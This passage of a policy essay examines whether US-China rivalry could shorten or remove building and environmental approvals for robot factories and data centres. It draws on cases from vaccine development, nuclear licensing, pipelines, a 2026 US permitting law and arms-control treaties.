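Some local opposition continued even during the Second World War. The federal government planned a permanent town for the workers at Willow Run, Ford's huge bomber plant near Detroit. Ford and local officials fought the plan, and the workers mostly got temporary housing, but the factory went ahead.

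### Vaccines, pipelines and reactors

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines, began in May 2020. The Food and Drug Administration authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The fastest vaccine before that, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop.

The government achieved this without skipping the trials. Pfizer and Moderna tested their vaccines on more than 70,000 people, and the agency insisted on a median of two months of safety data after the last dose, although the White House objected. Most of the time saved came from doing steps in parallel. The government committed billions of dollars to production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so manufacturing overlapped with approval. Two older laws helped by allowing emergency authorisation and protecting manufacturers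 from most lawsuits.

A government could do the same for robot factories by covering the losses of developers who start building and then fail to get a permit. But in many cases it would first have to change the law, because pollution rules have usually forbidden construction before the permit arrives. Other steps can also cause delays. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then, because hospitals and states were not ready to administer the vaccines.

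The oil shock of 1973 did not speed up nuclear construction in the United States. Arab oil producers cut off exports to the country that October, and on 7 November President Nixon asked regulators to help reduce the time needed to bring a nuclear plant into operation from ten years to six. Instead, plants took longer. Reactors that opened in the late 1980s had typically been under construction for more than ten years, and utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. High interest rates and weak demand for electricity caused many of those cancellations, so faster licensing might not have saved the plants. Still, a security reason to build, a president's support and a fast-growing industry were not enough to shorten construction or prevent the cancellations.

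The same crisis did help win approval for the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline, which a court had blocked in 1970. In November 1973 Congress approved the pipeline by name and barred most further lawsuits over its environmental review, and oil began flowing in 1977. The embargo was only partly responsible, because the Senate had already voted for the limit on lawsuits in July. A legislature can more easily exempt one named project than a whole industry, because far fewer people live near it and they may not find allies elsewhere.

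France responded to the oil shock with a much larger programme. In March 1974 its government decided to build reactors on a national scale, and nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from under 10% to about 75% by 1990. One state-owned utility built the plants, and the national government controlled the licensing. But President Mitterrand cancelled the plant planned at Plogoff, in Brittany, soon after winning the 1981 election, after years of protest there.

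### Who can lift American approvals

An American president has limited power to override the law, even in wartime. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so, and the steelworkers then struck for seven weeks.

Congress can pass laws to speed up permitting, and recently did so with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The law tightens deadlines for environmental reviews, exempts projects with little federal involvement, and generally gives opponents 150 days to challenge an approval (MPR News, *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson linked it to national security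 and competition with China.

This is direct evidence that rivalry can help to shorten approvals. But rivalry wasn't the only motive and may not have been the main one. Supporters talked mostly about electricity bills, and the law requires data centres to pay for the power they use. Blum (2026) notes in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* that versions of the reform had stalled for decades. The House passed it by 249 votes to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour, and it was less likely to pass once Democrats took control in January. Even with a dangerous rival, the country needed an affordability campaign, concessions to critics and the pressure of an approaching change of control to pass the reform.

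The law may last longer than an executive order. Blum reports that it makes permits harder for later administrations to withdraw, which would protect solar farms as well as pipelines. Even a short waiver can have permanent effects, because a factory that opens under it will usually stay open after it ends. But an industrial explosion that took four years to double electricity output would continue through at least one presidential election, and each new round of factories would need new approvals.

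State and local governments control many of the approvals that matter most for data centres. Most data centres stand on private land, where those governments decide, according to *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026). The new US permitting law does reduce some state powers, including the power to challenge a project over water quality. New York used this kind of power in 2016, when it refused a water permit for the Constitution gas pipeline, which federal regulators had approved in 2014. The developers abandoned the project in 2020.

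Governors and legislatures have other ways to stop a project. According to Liu and colleagues, newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states campaigned on pausing or restricting data centres. The law offers local governments technical help in assessing proposals but leaves zoning decisions to them.

Congress could go further. In 1996 it barred local governments from rejecting mobile phone towers over the health effects of radio waves, as long as the towers met federal standards. It could probably write a similar rule for factories or data centres. The obstacle is political, since members would be taking a power away from their own voters during a backlash. Liu and colleagues report that even the new law could intensify the opposition.

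### What the fast-track measures have changed so far

The new law is too recent to have affected any project. The administration has been trying to speed up approvals since January 2025, but most of its figures measure activity rather than waiting times. 100 Percent Fed Up's *President Trump's Permitting Overhaul Just Hit A Major New Milestone* (2026), a post on a partisan site, repeats White House figures from June 2026. They include 195 new exclusions from detailed environmental review and more than 60 agencies that have revised or are revising their procedures.

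The most informative figure in that list is for oil and gas drilling. The administration reports approving about 64% more drilling permits on federal and tribal land than the previous one did over the same part of its term. If that is right, an agency can approve a lot more when its leaders want it to. But an economy that doubled every year would need the number of approvals to double every year too. The permit count also doesn't show how long applicants waited or whether they drilled.

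The clearest time saving is for gas pipelines, where the wait between the finished review and the final order fell by 76 days. That is a substantial cut to one step, but small compared with the years a pipeline can spend in planning, review and court. Neither figure covers data centres, most of which need no federal permit for their site.

Some federal measures help developers avoid a delay instead of shortening it. In the summer of 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency exempted off-grid power plants from certain acid rain rules. A data centre with its own gas plant can then start up without waiting years for a grid connection. But an on-site plant brings pollution closer to the neighbours. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that finishing all the gas plants now planned at American data centres would raise the power sector's emissions by about 10% from their 2025 level. Pollution is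 already one reason people oppose data centres, so these plants could make the next approval harder to get.

### Whether authoritarian states have an advantage

Davidson and MacAskill ask whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether one could lose the race to artificial general intelligence but still achieve industrial dominance. Approvals are a plausible source of such an advantage, because a government that controls the courts and the press can clear a site quickly and give residents little chance to object. It can also hold down consumption, which leaves more output to reinvest.

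China adds generating capacity faster than the United States, with about 430 gigawatts in 2024 compared with about 50. This increased China's total capacity by about 15%, while its electricity use grew by about 7%, a rate that would double it in ten years. To keep up, the United States would need much faster approvals than it has now, but it wouldn't need to abolish them. Rivalry gives a government a reason to grow as fast as its rival, which may be much slower than the maximum rate. China might build much faster once robots made it worthwhile, because its present growth depends on demand for power as well as on how fast officials approve plants.

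Authoritarian governments also give way to objections. In 2007 protesters in Xiamen, China, objected to a large chemical plant, and the authorities moved it to another city. China approved no inland nuclear plants for more than a decade after the 2011 Fukushima accident. A ruler who feared losing control of AI could order robot factories to stop without having to persuade a legislature.

Democracies have sometimes won contests of production. In 1944 the United States built more than twice as many military aircraft as Germany (about 40,000) and more than three times as many as Japan (about 28,000). The US economy was much larger, so this doesn't prove that democracies mobilise better, but it does show that they can mobilise well enough to win. The French reactor programme suggests that central control over approvals may matter more than authoritarian rule.

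Any authoritarian advantage is probably largest at the start, when a democracy is still debating whether to change its laws. A democracy could partly make up for slow permits by saving more. In the toy model, a country with a two-year wait for permits that reinvested everything would grow at 0.37 a year, almost as fast as a country with no wait that consumed half of what it could reinvest. But if the authoritarian country also reinvested everything, the democracy could keep up only by shortening its wait for permits.

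### Whether rivals could agree to go slower

The race argument assumes that the two leading countries, the United States and China, will keep racing. In September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence, which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dialogue covers the technology's risks and benefits, and that the two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. At Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work, and that Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese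 companies at the same time.

None of these agreements limits how many chips, robots or factories either country may build. Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against either counting on a slowdown or ruling one out, and that still seems right. After the summit, analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to continue.

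Some people who build AI or forecast its progress also want a slower pace. Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow the use of new models inside AI companies, and the AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to slow down together. Both proposals mainly concern AI, but a slowdown would also weaken the case for waiving building permits, because a government has less to fear from a rival whose robots won't be ready for years.

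Rivals have limited their military industries before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the size of their battleship fleets. The treaty lasted until the end of 1936, when Japan's withdrawal took effect. Compliance was fairly easy to check because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, which is also true of a steelworks or a large robot factory. But navies moved some of their spending into cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number. Cheating would also bring gains much sooner in an automated economy, where a country that secretly broke a freeze could double its industry in a year. Inspectors would therefore have to catch it within months.

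Binder argues that some third country would allow the robots despite such an agreement. But that country might be unable to get them, since Davidson notes that no country can currently make advanced chips on its own. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that even a small nation with a long enough lead could outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. That is a large exception, because the United States and China together could do both. The embargo would become harder to maintain as robots spread and more countries learned to make them, so this objection to Binder's argument is stronger for the first few years than for later ones.

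### Shortened, moved or removed

Rivalry between states could shorten approvals, remove them, or move construction to places that require fewer. Companies already have strong reasons to build abroad. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if American companies lead in AI, because most of the world's factories and manual workers are elsewhere. For example, American AI systems might direct workers building the first new robots in German factories.

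Growth would not be delayed for long if most of the world refused to allow robot factories. If the places that allow them start with a fraction f of the world's industry, they need log₂(1/f) doublings to reach the size the whole world's industry had at the start. At one doubling a year, that takes two years if they start with a quarter of the world's industry and just under seven if they start with 1%. This assumes that they can still buy ore and equipment from the rest of the world, which would be a poor assumption for the smallest of them.

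Moving production abroad solves a company's problem more fully than a government's, because a government that fears a rival wants factories it can rely on in a war. But it may accept a plant in an allied country because that is easier than overruling its own towns. American counties could therefore keep their power to refuse new factories while American companies built them in Mexico, Japan or the Persian Gulf.

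The evidence best supports an outcome in which rivalry shortens approvals and moves some construction abroad. Governments under pressure have exempted named projects, set deadlines, limited lawsuits and paid companies to start work early. The conversion of American industry during the Second World War came closest to building without approvals, but most of today's approvals did not exist then. Removing them all would probably require fear as strong as that after Pearl Harbor and a legislature willing to overrule states and towns. Such fear might arise only after a rival had visibly pulled ahead, when much of the delay would already have happened.

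Shortening approvals raises a growth estimate much less than eliminating them, because removing the last remaining year of waiting raises growth the most. Even if rivalry cut a five-year wait to one year, the toy model's growth rate would recover less than half of what it had lost to the wait. No recent American reform has achieved so large a reduction across the board.
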